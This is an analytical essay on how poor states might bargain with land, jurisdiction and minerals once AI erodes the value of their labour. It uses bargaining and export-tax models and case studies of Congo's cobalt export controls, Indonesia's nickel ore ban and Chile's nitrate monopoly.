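# Territory, jurisdiction and natural resources as the bargaining assets of poor states under advanced AI

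## How control of territory and law becomes bargaining power

Every state, however poor, controls assets that others may lawfully use only with its permission, including land, sites for power stations and data centres, minerals, fishing waters, airspace, filings for satellite orbits, its legal system and its votes in international bodies. Its bargaining power is what it can get for that permission, whether money, technology, protection or access to other people's machines. International law determines who may grant permission. The economics of bargaining helps to estimate what the state will get for it, which is often far less than the asset is worth to the buyer.

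Artificial intelligence (AI) has given this old subject a new urgency, because it threatens the other thing poor countries sell, which is labor.

### When labor stops selling

South Korea's income per person was $67 in 1953 and about $33,000 in 2020. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) presents cheap labor as central to that rise, alongside strong institutions and American support. A garment worker paid $3 a day can compete with an American paid $150 because the difference can cover shipping costs and a good deal of inefficiency. A machine that sews for less than $3 a day would remove that advantage. Call-center and data-labeling work, which Kenya has sought as a way to skip the factory stage, may be automated even sooner, since software can take it over without anyone building a factory.

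Full automation is the end point, where machines can do all economically useful work more cheaply than people, so human labor earns almost nothing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models a similar economy, in which computing hardware can perform all economically valuable work. In that model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labor's share of national income converges to zero. This is a little milder than full automation as defined here, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be enough to live on, and a wage tied to the cost of computing is low only if computing is cheap. Territory matters most under the harsher assumption that wages almost disappear.

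The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that poor states will be left with natural-resource exports and a very narrow economic base. In the worst of three scenarios for the global South in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026), land and natural resources are nearly all that keeps a country relevant, and outsiders extract them with hardly any local participation. Lechuga López and Lara think a milder, slower exclusion is more plausible. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, worry that returns to natural resources could also decline, along with returns to labor.

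Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, sees more room to bargain. A country without frontier AI can offer sites, electricity or political tolerance for American data centres in return for access to the models, and one that hosts military bases or supplies key exports may not even need to build data centres. But he has middle powers in mind, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. He thinks low- and middle-income countries usually have no strategically vital assets to bargain with. Whether he is right depends on the evidence and on which assets one counts.

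### What the law gives a state to sell

A residual asset is something that a state still controls and others want when the state's labor has lost its market value. The likely buyer is an AI-owning power, meaning a state or state-backed company that controls frontier AI and the computing hardware it runs on.

A state's legal claim to its land, energy sites and minerals rests on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 1803* (1962) describes as a right of "peoples and nations". The Assembly adopted the resolution by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, an entry in the UN's online library of international law. Assembly resolutions do not bind states by themselves, but the International Court of Justice has since treated the principle as customary law, which is binding.

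The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention gives each coastal state an exclusive economic zone, extending up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where only that state may license fishing and mining. Farther out, a company that wants to mine the seabed needs a state to sponsor it before the International Seabed Authority and take responsibility for supervising it. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Satellite operators must go through a government to file for frequencies and orbital positions with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates them. A state's power to write its own law, and so to charter companies or register ships, comes with statehood and needs no treaty. The UN Charter gives each member one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with around ten thousand people,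 has the same voting power there as India.

Each of these is essentially a right to refuse. That right gives a state bargaining power only if refusal would leave the other side worse off, and the next step is to work out by how much.

### The gap between best and second best

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational parties should each expect from a deal that would benefit both. He set a few conditions. The parties do not settle for a bargain if another would leave both better off. Two parties in identical positions get identical results. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway does not change the outcome, and neither does changing the scale on which each party measures its satisfaction. The only outcome that meets all these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Where money can change hands freely,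 each side makes the same money profit.

What a party gets if no deal is made is its outside option, and the better it is, the stronger that party's position. Let V be what a site is worth to a buyer, B the buyer's outside option, F the state's own fallback and p the price. The buyer gains V − p − B from a deal and the state gains p − F. The product is largest when

p = F + (V − B − F)/2

Suppose a site is worth 100 to a company planning a data centre. The company's fallback is the next best site, which is worth 80 to it if the owner has no other customer and would accept almost nothing for it. The state has no other use for its land, so its fallback is 0. The deal therefore creates a surplus of 20. If the two sides split it equally, the state gets 10 and the company keeps 90.

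Now suppose AI makes computing so productive that the two sites are worth 1,000 and 990. The surplus is 10, and the state gets 5. Its income from the land has halved even though the land is worth ten times as much, because its bargaining power depends on the gap between the best site and the second best, not on total value. There is some reason to expect AI to narrow such gaps, since anything that makes sites in general more productive, such as cheaper cooling or robot construction crews, raises the value of the second site along with the first. AI can also widen them. If the values went to 1,000 and 700 because one site sat beside the only large river, the state would get 150.

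Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, sets out another way to model the bargaining, the outside option principle, under which an alternative offer matters only if it beats what a party would have got without it. Two equally patient sides would split the full 100 and take 50 each. But the company can get 80 elsewhere, so it can credibly threaten to leave, and the state has to settle for 20. In the richer world the state settles for 10. Both amounts are double those in Nash's split, so the proportional fall is the same. The two approaches give different results when the second site is poor. If it were worth only 40, the company's threat would not be credible, and the state would get 50 under Muthoo's principle, against 30 under Nash's split. So the rule about the gap is most reliable where buyers have decent alternatives, which for ordinary land they probably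 do.

Muthoo also gives reasons to doubt that a poor state would get its half. Patience gives a party bargaining power, but a poor government that needs money this year will accept a lower price to get it sooner. Risk aversion also weakens its position. Full automation would presumably make both problems worse, since a government that can no longer tax wages has less to live on while it waits. Being visibly unable to concede helps a weak party. A government that has promised its voters a minimum price, and would suffer badly for breaking that promise, can get more than one that is free to concede, though there may be no deal if the buyer has made a promise of its own.

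The first state would gain more from joining forces with its rival than from patience or promises. If the owners of the two best sites negotiate as one, and the third site is worth 40, the company's outside option drops from 80 to 40 and the pair gets 30, compared with the 10 the first state would have got alone. The two states then have to agree on how to divide the 30, and each has to trust the other not to sign separately.

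The analysis so far assumes, as Nash did, that neither side can affect the other's welfare without its agreement. Between states that is often false, and coercion can reduce what the state gets even when the law and the site stay the same. If the buyer's government could seize the site at a cost of 5, its outside option would be 95 and the state would get 2.5. If it could instead impose penalties worth 10 when the state refuses, the state's fallback would be −10 and it would accept 5.

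### Withholding, and the best export tax

Unlike sites, minerals are sold by the ton, to many buyers, in competition with other producers. A state can use its control over them to sell less and charge more, through a quota or an export tax. Either can raise the rent, which is the amount an asset earns, because it is scarce, above what it takes to keep it in use.

How far to go depends on the residual demand elasticity: the percentage by which one seller's sales fall when it raises its price by one percent, after buyers and rival sellers have adjusted. Call it e. Let s be the seller's share of the market, d the elasticity of world demand and r the elasticity of the rivals' supply. When the price rises by one percent, buyers cut their purchases by d percent of the whole market. Rivals, who hold a share of 1 − s, expand by r percent, which takes another (1 − s)r percent of the market. The seller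 bears the entire loss on a base of only s, so

e = (d + (1 − s)r)/s

Selling one more ton brings in the price p, less what the seller loses because its other tons now sell for slightly less. The net addition to revenue is p(1 − 1/e), where e is the price elasticity of demand for the country's exports. The country does best to increase sales until this equals the cost of producing the extra ton. The gap between price and cost is then 1/e of the price, which is the best export tax as a share of what the buyer pays. The idea dates to 1906, and *Market Power and Export Taxes* (Solleder 2018) uses it to study what governments actually do.

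Three cases show how much turns on the inputs. The last column assumes that a ton costs 25 to produce.

| Seller | s | d | r | e | Best tax | Price per ton, and tax within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant, short run | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 75% | 100, of which 75 |
| Dominant, long run | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 33% | 37.5, of which 12.5 |
| Small, short run | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1 | 16.5 | 6% | 26.6, of which 1.6 |

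A share of three quarters is rare, though the Democratic Republic of Congo comes close to it in mined cobalt. In the short run, a seller with that share can take three quarters of the price the buyer pays. Over time, buyers find other materials and rivals open new mines, and the best tax falls to a third of the price. Even a third is too high, because it assumes the seller keeps its three-quarters share while rivals expand. If the share falls to half, the long-run tax is 17 percent. The small seller gets almost no bargaining power from withholding supply, in the short or long run.

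The tax a government charges in the short run affects what it can charge in the long run. A tax of 75 percent gives others a reason to open a rival mine or look for another material, so a government that charges the rate in the first row will reach the second row sooner. An AI-owning power that can speed up materials research might bring that about sooner still. Solleder gives three conditions for the textbook tax to pay: trading partners do not retaliate, the tax does not prompt anyone to develop substitutes, and the government knows the elasticity it faces. A poor state's finance ministry can seldom be sure of any of them.

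Governments still seem to respond to market power. Solleder found that, across 39 countries, export taxes were higher on products where the exporter faced less elastic foreign demand. Most of these countries could set the taxes freely, because World Trade Organization rules restrict export taxes only for some recent members. Yet they taxed only 1.3 percent of the products they exported, at an average of about 18 percent. Congo taxed 63 products in 2009, at an average of 1.2 percent. The correlation suggests that officials know roughly where they have market power, but it cannot show that the taxes left their countries better off.

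### Four questions for every case

The bargaining power a state gets from a residual asset depends on whether the buyer needs it, whether the buyer can find a substitute, whether the state can exclude others from it, and whether the state captures the rent.

Scarcity alone does not make others need an asset. Most desert land, for example, rents for very little even though its supply is fixed. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes reproducible goods very cheap while land, location and energy connections stay scarce, but scarcity rents rise only under particular conditions on spending. A fixed stock of computing hardware, for instance, earns a lasting rent only while its capacity is a binding limit on what people want to do.

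Substitution means that the buyer switches to another supplier, material or technology. It determines the 80 in the bargaining example and both elasticities in the tax formula, and it is the main reason leverage is temporary.

A state can have legal title to a resource without being able to exclude others from it. If it cannot patrol its waters, for example, other people catch fish that legally belong to it. States can also lose control without force. Although *Resolution 1803* affirms sovereignty over natural resources, *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of lithium mines and refineries from 2015 to 2024, concludes that a country's mineral resources do not by themselves determine whether its own refiners can get ore. Even Australia and Canada, both relatively strong states, list foreign investors' influence over mineral supply chains as a concern.

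State capture of rent is the share of an asset's rent that reaches the state's treasury rather than foreign owners, contractors or officials. If a site yields 10 in rent, but a tax holiday gives back 4 and officials pocket 3, the state has captured 30 percent. Even full capture would not determine who benefits at home. Resolution 1803 requires that sovereignty over resources serve national development and the people's well-being, but buyers don't have to check whether it does. According to The Argument, automation would make this much worse. Extraction would need legal authority but no local workers, so whoever controlled the internationally recognized government would collect all the rent and have little reason to share it. The article predicts coups because seizing the government would then be worth a great deal.

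Some of the clearest evidence on these questions comes from middle-income states and a dependent territory, because the asset is easiest to see there. This tilts the sample toward places that had something to sell. A landlocked country with ordinary farmland, no dominant mineral and neighbors with cheaper electricity has the same rights under Resolution 1803 as any other, but its best site may be little or no better than the buyer's next choice.

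## Congo's limits on cobalt exports

The Democratic Republic of Congo mined about 73 percent of the world's cobalt in 2025, which puts it in a better position than most poor states to gain by withholding a mineral. Its government has been trying to do so since February 2025, first with a total export ban, then with quotas, and since 30 November 2026 with a second total ban. Most cobalt goes into lithium-ion batteries, and smaller amounts go into jet engines, magnets and cutting tools. Congo's cobalt is mined together with copper, and this affects almost every part of the policy.

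### From glut to ban, twice

The average cash price of cobalt on the London Metal Exchange fell from $28.83 a pound in 2022 to $15.48 in 2023 and $11.84 in 2024, according to Ewing (2026), in *Cobalt*, a summary for the US Geological Survey. The main cause was oversupply. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), an industry publication, estimates that Congo alone added 118,000 tons to yearly supply between 2020 and 2025. Since the miners were digging mainly for copper, a low cobalt price gave them little reason to stop. By mid-February 2025, the price of cobalt hydroxide, the half-processed material that Congo mostly exports, was about $5.60 a pound delivered to China, at or below the cost of producing it. Congo taxes cobalt exports on their market price, so its revenue fell too.

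On 22 February 2025 the government banned all cobalt exports for four months, and in June it extended the ban by three months. The price of cobalt hydroxide doubled within weeks, then hardly moved until the summer because Chinese refiners had plenty in stock. It rose again as those stocks ran down.

On 16 October 2025, Congo replaced its export ban with quotas of 18,125 tons for the rest of that year and 96,600 tons for each of 2026 and 2027. Yu and Camposano (2025), analysts at S&P Global, calculated that the annual quota was 48 percent below 2024 exports. Delays in testing and paperwork then kept nearly all the cobalt in the country until 2026. Cobalt hydroxide ended 2025 at $25.25 a pound, more than four times its January price.

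The regulator, known as ARECOMS, let miners carry their unused 2025 quotas into the spring of 2026. But at the end of June it decided that miners would forfeit any first-half export rights they had not used by 30 June, and that these rights would pass to a "strategic quota" under state control, according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). Exporters hurried to beat the deadline, and hydroxide shipments in June were 93 percent higher than in May, according to *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) by the price-reporting company SMM. Cargo sent through the port of Durban takes two to three months to reach China, so much of the June shipments would have arrived in August and September.

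The price of cobalt fell by 24 percent in September. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Мировые цены на кобальт упали на 24% в сентябре* (2026), attributed the fall to weaker demand from China. The deadline probably made it worse, because it gave miners a reason to ship as much as they could at once, even though the government wanted to keep cobalt scarce.

The price of cobalt fell from $55,900 a ton in June to about $33,500 by late November, according to allAfrica's *Le pays suspend ses exportations de cobalt dès le 30 novembre* (2026). ARECOMS suspended all exports from 30 November until further notice and promised to review the decision after four months. In the week before the suspension began, the price of refined cobalt in China rose by about 14 percent, according to the financial site 中财网's *刚果金钴出口禁令引爆价格 锂价破位后迎筑底窗口* (2026).

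| Date | Price per ton | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $13,000 | No export limits |
| March 2025 | $25,400 | First ban in force |
| End of September 2025 | $33,600 | Quotas just announced |
| End of December 2025 | $55,700 | Quotas in force, shipments delayed |
| 24 June 2026 | $56,000 | Miners rushing to use their quotas |
| September 2026 | $42,300 | June shipments reaching China |
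| Late November 2026 | $33,500 | Second ban announced |

The first five prices are for hydroxide, converted from dollars per pound. The June 2026 price comes from the Cobalt Institute's *Quarterly Cobalt Market Update Overview 2026 2Q* (2026). The last two prices are for "cobalt" in general, but this matters little because the same report put the price of refined metal within about 3 percent of the hydroxide price. In November the price was still more than two and a half times its level before the first ban, but it had returned to about its level when Congo announced the quotas.

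### What the controls earned

A higher price helps Congo only if it makes up for the tons not sold. Before the quotas began, Yu and Camposano estimated that Congo's exports in 2027 would be worth the same as in 2024 if refined cobalt averaged $16 a pound, and 24 percent more at $20. The price rose to about $26 in the spring of 2026 and then fell back. The November price works out to about $15.

The export figures allow a rough estimate for the first two years. Congo shipped 44,500 tons in 2025, nearly all of it before the ban, according to *Congo copper exports up 10% last year as boom extends*. SMM counted 41,100 tons in the first half of 2026. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports 61,441 tons for the first nine months of 2026, against more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. The table below assumes that miners shipped at the full quota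 rate in October and November. For comparison, it also assumes that without controls Congo would have exported 200,000 tons a year, about its 2024 level, at the January 2025 price.

| Period | Tons | Assumed price per ton | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44,500 | $13,000 | $0.6 billion |
| January–June 2026 | 41,100 | $56,000 | $2.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | 20,300 | $50,000 | $1.0 billion |
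| October–November 2026 | 16,100 | $38,000 | $0.6 billion |
| Two years with controls | 122,000 | | $4.5 billion |
| Two years without controls | 400,000 | $13,000 | $5.2 billion |

Over 2025 and 2026 together, the controls appear to have slightly reduced Congo's export revenue, because the country sold almost nothing for ten months while the price was rising. In 2026 alone, they appear to have raised revenue to about $3.9 billion, compared with $2.6 billion without them. The two-year result depends heavily on what the price would have been without the controls. If the glut had pushed it down to an average of about $5.10 a pound, Congo would have earned the same amount over the two years with or without them. That is quite possible, since the price had already fallen to $5.60 when the ban began and the mines were still producing more than buyers wanted.

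Congo also still has most of the cobalt it did not sell. It mined close to 200,000 tons in 2025 and exported less than a quarter of that, so around 150,000 tons stayed in the country. This would be worth $5 billion at the November price, but it is more than half of what the world uses in a year, and Congo could not sell it quickly without bringing the price back down. Cobalt hydroxide is also a damp paste that degrades unless someone controls its temperature and exposure to air.

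Congolese officials defend the policy partly as a way to raise revenue and partly as a way to gain influence over the price. "We lost fiscal revenue due to the systematic decline in prices," the finance minister said in The Guardian Nigeria's *DR Congo resumes cobalt exports after 10-month halt*. He found it unacceptable that a country supplying 70 percent of a strategic product had no influence over its price. The regulator, ARECOMS, justified the second ban as a response to oversupply, rising inventories and speculation. Eric Kalala, who runs the state cobalt company, Entreprise Générale du Cobalt (EGC), argued in S&P Global's *Congo's cobalt export restrictions boost prices, spur sustainable growth* (2026) that the aim was a fair price and a steady supply, and that new investment showed the policy was working. He also said that quotas would not change once set, but a month later the regulator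 cancelled the unused ones, and in November it stopped exports altogether. A buyer deciding whether to use cobalt in its next battery would probably give those decisions more weight than Kalala's assurance.

### Who holds the quotas, and who keeps the money

ARECOMS divides 87,000 of the 96,600 tons among mining companies, roughly in proportion to what each exported in the three years to the end of 2024. It can assign the other 9,600 tons, called the strategic quota, to projects it considers nationally important. According to the International Energy Agency's summary, *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025*, three groups get nothing: companies other than EGC that exported less than 100 tons in 2024, refiners that have not run a mine in the past five years, and companies whose reserves have run out.

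Before shipping, a company must pay a 10 percent royalty on its whole quota and send a sample for testing. It can lose its quota for processing other companies' ore, transferring the quota or failing to use it. In February 2026 the regulator halted exports from Lualaba, the province that ships about nine tenths of Congo's hydroxide, because test results did not match what companies had declared. The controls seem to be working, since Chinese imports of half-processed cobalt in August 2025 were more than 90 percent lower than a year earlier, as Lee and Clowes (2025) reported in *Congo's cobalt export shock spurs rally and doubts over supply*. Enforcement is probably easier because a few large companies do most of the mining and truck heavy loads to a few ports.

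Foreign companies mine most of Congo's cobalt. Three of them, the Chinese company CMOC, the Swiss company Glencore and the Kazakh company Eurasian Resources Group, together produced more than 78 percent of it in 2025. CMOC runs the two largest mines. The first export quotas gave CMOC a little over a third of the total, Glencore 22 percent and Eurasian Resources 12 percent. Most of the metal goes to China, which refined 79 percent of the world's cobalt in 2025.

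Congo captures less of the rent when it hands out export quotas free. A quota and an export tax can produce the same scarcity and price, but the government collects the increase under a tax, while a free quota leaves most of it with whoever holds the quota. For example, Lee and Clowes put CMOC's allowance for 2026 at 31,200 tons, only 27 percent of what its Congolese mines produced in 2024. At the June 2026 price, those tons would sell for about $1.7 billion, compared with about $1.5 billion for the company's entire 2024 output at the price before the ban.

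The treasury's royalty in June was a tenth of $25.40, or $2.54 a pound. If hydroxide costs about $5.60 a pound to produce, the rent (price minus production cost) was just under $20 a pound, and the royalty took about 13 percent of it. If copper revenue already covers the cost of mining, cobalt's production cost is lower, the rent is larger and the royalty's share is closer to 10 percent. Taxes on company profits, and dividends wherever the state owns shares, would add to the government's take. On the revenue estimates above, the royalty would have brought in about $390 million in 2026 with controls and $260 million without them. The USGS's *Congo (Kinshasa)* reports that the government received $5.6 billion from mining in 2023, and the extra $130 million is about 2 percent of that.

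The June forfeiture may have been an attempt to capture more of the rent. Rights that private miners failed to use passed to the state, and EGC, which buys from small-scale miners, increased its shipments that month by more than any other exporter. That moves some of the rent into public hands without a new tax, although whether it reaches the budget depends on how EGC is run. The free quotas may also have made the policy workable. Africa Intelligence, in *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026), described mounting pressure from Chinese operators even under the existing rules, and a tax that took most of the price increase would presumably have provoked more.

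### Strong at first, weaker later

Theory predicts that a dominant seller does well until buyers and rivals have had time to adjust. They had several ways to do so.

Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no cobalt and already had a large share of the Chinese market before the ban. These batteries store less energy for their weight, but Yu and Camposano judged them good enough for ordinary cars. They estimated that cobalt at $20 a pound would add $640 to $1,080 to the cost of an electric car with a nickel-rich battery in Europe or the United States in 2030. That is a modest sum for a driver, but carmakers have been working hard to cut costs of that size. The loss of demand for cobalt may be permanent, because a manufacturer that has switched to a different battery has little reason to switch back.

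Indonesia, the second-largest cobalt producer, raised its output by 29 percent in 2025 to 42,500 tons, about as much as Congo exported that year. The Cobalt Institute expects Indonesia to add more new supply than Congo by 2030. But in 2026 the war in Iran cut off much of the sulphur that Indonesian plants need, and the institute expected the country's cobalt output to fall that year. This shortage at its main rival was lucky for Congo, but the price of cobalt still fell.

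Recycling grew fastest. Its share of China's cobalt raw material rose from about 13 percent in early 2025 to about 34 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to SMM's *Expectations vs Fundamentals* (2026). Chinese output of recycled cobalt salts roughly doubled over the year to June 2026, an increase of about 2,000 tons a month. Over a full year, that increase would replace about a quarter of Congo's quota. Some refiners also dissolved refined metal instead of using hydroxide, drawing on stocks that companies had built up when metal was cheap.

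Glencore responded to the limits by shifting its attention to copper, and some producers can leave cobalt in the waste from their copper plants and recover it later. The Cobalt Institute expected Congo's mines to produce 34,500 tons less cobalt in 2026. The country's copper exports reached a record 1.72 million tons in the first half of that year, as Reuters reported in *Congo copper exports hit record levels as sales to US and Europe double* (2026). Because copper exports can continue, Congo loses unusually little by withholding cobalt. A state that stopped exports from a mine with only one product would have to close the mine, and would lose the jobs and taxes too.

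The export and price figures give a crude estimate of Congo's residual demand elasticity, or how sharply its sales fall as its price rises. At an elasticity of 1, withholding exports brings in no extra revenue. For changes this large, dividing the logarithm of the fall in sales by the logarithm of the rise in price gives a usable figure. In the first half of 2026 Congo exported 59 percent less than in the first half of 2024, and the price was 4.3 times its level before the ban, which gives an elasticity of about 0.6. Over the first nine months exports were down 58 percent, and by late November the price was only 2.6 times its level before the ban, which gives about 0.9.

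Congo's position weakened within a year, much as the theory predicts. But weak demand would have produced the same pattern even if buyers had found no new sources, and SMM reported poor orders from battery makers throughout the first half of 2026. The recycling figures are better evidence of substitution because they measure it directly. The cobalt piled up in Congo may also have lowered the price, since every buyer knew the government could release it.

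Yu and Camposano forecast that Congo's share of mined supply would drop from 75 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2026 and stay below that until 2035. At a 50 percent share, the export-tax formula set out earlier puts the best long-run tax at only 17 percent of the price. Part of the drop is Congo's choice, since its mines could produce more if the government let them. The loss becomes permanent only to the extent that others build plants in the meantime, and S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025) described many already under construction.

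### Indonesia's ban on nickel ore

Indonesia's cobalt output is largely the result of a different kind of export restriction. In 2020 the government banned exports of raw nickel ore but let companies export nickel they had processed in the country. The ban was meant to attract factories, and it could do so without reducing the amount of nickel reaching the world market.

Companies built plants in Indonesia that treat ore with acid under high pressure, although projects using this method elsewhere had tended to run late and over budget. The plants use a layer of ore that miners used to throw away, which also contains cobalt. Indonesia began making the resulting nickel-cobalt mixture only in 2021, and by 2025 it was producing more cobalt than all other countries except Congo combined. It has also started to refine cobalt, but its share of world refining was only 3 percent in 2025.

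The Cobalt Institute credits part of this speed to cheap Chinese capital, and Chinese companies were involved in both of the Indonesian projects that added most to refined metal output in 2025. The ban therefore moved processing to Indonesia, but not all of the profit. Output figures do not measure the state's gain, which depends on the taxes the plants pay, any tax relief the government gave to attract them and how much of them Indonesians own. Local processing also created a new dependence on imported sulphur, three quarters of which comes from the Middle East through the Strait of Hormuz. When the war in Iran closed that route, average operating costs at the acid plants roughly doubled.

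Congo has tried the same thing with less success. In 2013 it moved to ban exports of copper and cobalt concentrate, the crushed and enriched ore, but repeatedly waived the ban because the country had too few processing plants and unreliable electricity. Miners did later build plants that process concentrate into hydroxide. On 29 June 2026 the government banned concentrate exports again, and the new order lets the mines minister grant one-year waivers, as Nibramich (2026) noted in *DRC bans copper and cobalt concentrate exports to boost local processing*. The new ban probably changes little for cobalt, since most of it already leaves the country as hydroxide. The next step, making battery chemicals, would need more power, better transport and trained workers, as Kalala acknowledged.

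Both governments wanted jobs as well as revenue, and full automation would eliminate most of the jobs. A processing plant would still give the host state bargaining power. Once a foreign company has spent money on a plant it cannot move, the government can raise taxes and the company may well stay and pay them. This shift of power is known as the obsolescing bargain. Ore in the ground gives a state no such leverage over an investor who has not yet spent anything. The leverage lasts only as long as the plant does, however, and a company that expects the government to use it will ask for guarantees before building.

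### Minerals for protection

Congo has also used its minerals to seek help in a war. The M23 rebel group has been fighting government forces in the east, and Congo accuses neighbouring Rwanda of backing it. The United States brokered a peace deal between Congo and Rwanda in June 2025, and the two countries confirmed it in Washington that December. Congo also signed a partnership with the United States that lets American investors bid first on certain mineral projects and is meant to encourage spending on mines and infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026).

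Without a deal, Congo faced a continuing war, so it had reason to accept terms that a state at peace would have refused. The United States wanted a way into an industry that Chinese companies dominate. A second rich buyer should in principle improve Congo's bargaining position with the first, but Congo gives up part of that advantage if it lets one side bid before the other.

American money has arrived more slowly than the promises of it. A US government lender issued only a letter of interest in providing up to $1 billion for a railway that would carry minerals west to the Angolan port of Lobito. An American-backed consortium signed a non-binding agreement to buy 40 percent of Glencore's two main Congolese mines, valuing the mines at roughly $9 billion. The purchase price would go to Glencore, not Congo. In May 2026 EGC signed a preliminary agreement to supply an American processor. The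 share of Congo's copper going to the United States and Europe doubled in the first half of that year.

Protection has been harder to get. Fighting continued after the December signing, and the Cobalt Institute still described the conflict as unresolved in May 2026. The exchange is lopsided in a way that is hard to fix, because Congo can grant mining rights by signing a document, while its security depends on what the United States is willing to do month after month. If the protection fails, Congo's remedy is to withdraw access, which becomes harder once American companies have invested and their government has a reason to defend them.

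Washington may also need Congo less than the partnership implies. In late 2025 the United States and China agreed to a trade truce in which China suspended its export controls on rare earths, graphite, gallium and other minerals. New America, an American think tank, argued that the truce showed both powers would rather make deals with each other than with African producers. The truce gave the United States a better outside option, and Congo had no say in it.

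Cobalt is not a large expense for the United States either. Ewing estimates that the country consumed about $320 million worth in 2025, half of it in heat-resistant alloys, mainly for aircraft engines. The US government planned to buy 7,480 tons over five years for its defence stockpile, but cancelled the plan before the end of 2025. A real shortage would hurt, because cobalt is hard to replace in some of these uses. But a buyer that needs so little can pay a very high price and store several years' supply.

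AI depends on cobalt at most indirectly, although New America calls the metal essential to it. Of the 276,000 tons used worldwide in 2025, electric vehicles accounted for 113,000 and portable electronics for 93,000, and the Cobalt Institute does not count chips or data centres as a separate use. An economy run by machines might need a great many batteries for robots and vehicles, which would raise demand for cobalt, but it would also have strong reasons and better tools to make those batteries without it. Congo's copper may be a more durable asset, because data centres and the power lines that serve them use large amounts of it. But Congo is the second-largest copper producer, behind Chile, and has far less control over the price of copper than over that of cobalt.

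The partnership has not stopped Congo from withholding. The suspension of 30 November covers every mine and makes no exception for American buyers.

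## Chile's nitrate and the synthetic substitute

Chile had a near-monopoly on sodium nitrate, a salt that companies dug out of the Atacama Desert, and taxed its export for fifty years. That gave buyers and rivals time to make all the adjustments that Congo's buyers and rivals have only begun to make. Nitrate supplies the nitrogen plants need in a form their roots can absorb. It was also the main raw material for nitric acid, which is used to make most explosives.

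### A monopoly won by war

Before 1879 most of the known nitrate lay in Tarapacá, which belonged to Peru, and Antofagasta, which belonged to Bolivia. To control the trade, Peru set up a state trust in 1873 and passed a law in 1875 to expropriate the nitrate companies, according to Album Desierto's *Pre-Hispanic Period*, a timeline of the region. Chile then defeated both countries in the War of the Pacific (1879–83) and annexed both provinces, which gave it nearly all of the natural supply.

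Private companies did the mining, and British investors controlled about 60 percent of output by the mid-1890s, according to *La historia económica de Chile* (Cariola Sutter and Sunkel, 1982). The state made its money from a fixed export duty on each unit of weight. The book's figures for duties and tonnage work out to about 3.4 gold pesos per 100 kilograms, or roughly $12.50 a ton, in 1890, 1900 and 1910. The duty was more than 43 percent of the export value in the 1890s and about 30 percent in the years before the First World War, when prices were higher.

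From 1880 to 1924 the duty averaged a third of export value. The rest went about equally to production costs and company profits, so the state captured around half of the surplus. Congo's royalty took far less in June 2026, about 13 percent of the rent on cobalt.

| Year | Nitrate duties as share of ordinary state revenue | Chile's share of world nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 5% | |
| 1890 | 48% | |
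| 1894–95 | 56% | 73% |
| 1913 | 53% | 55% |
| 1918 | 45% | 40% |
| 1922 | 31% | 24% |
| 1924 | 40% | 34% |
| 1929–30 | 24% | about 20% |

Most of the revenue shares come from Cariola Sutter and Sunkel. Those for 1913 and 1929 come from Album Desierto's *Exports of Nitrate and their percentage of Contribution to the Ordinary Income*, which reproduces a Chilean history of 1930. *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016) gives the market shares for 1894 and 1918. The last market share is an estimate by Lüders and Wagner, cited in Harris's (2024) master's dissertation on whether nitrate wealth harmed Chile's development. The market-share sources don't all define the market the same way, but the downward trend is clear.

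Chile had lost a good part of its share of the nitrogen market before anyone sold synthetic nitrogen in large quantities. The main rival to Chilean nitrate in 1913 was ammonium sulphate, a by-product of heating coal in gasworks and coke ovens. The world produced 1.46 million tons of ammonium sulphate that year, compared with 2.77 million tons of Chilean nitrate, but ammonium sulphate contains more nitrogen per ton.

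### Nitrogen from the air

Air is nearly four fifths nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are bound in pairs so tightly that most plants cannot use them. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to combine nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, made the process work on an industrial scale. The first commercial factory opened in 1913.

The early plants got their hydrogen by passing steam over hot coke. They mixed it with nitrogen from the air, compressed the mixture to about 200 times normal air pressure and passed it over an iron catalyst at around 500°C. Some of the gas turned into ammonia:

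N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

High pressure helps because the reaction turns four molecules into two, which take up less room. Cooling the gas then liquefies the ammonia, so workers can draw it off and send the remaining gas through again. A second process, developed by Wilhelm Ostwald, makes nitric acid for explosives by burning ammonia in air over platinum and dissolving the resulting gases in water.

Germany bought a third of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 but none from 1915 to 1918, because the British naval blockade cut off the supply, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. Germany could not make shells without nitric acid, and some historians believe it would have run out of munitions and lost the war by 1915 if it had not been able to make nitrogen compounds at home. The cost of synthetic nitrogen therefore hardly mattered, and Germany built plants that might have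 taken decades to appear in peacetime.

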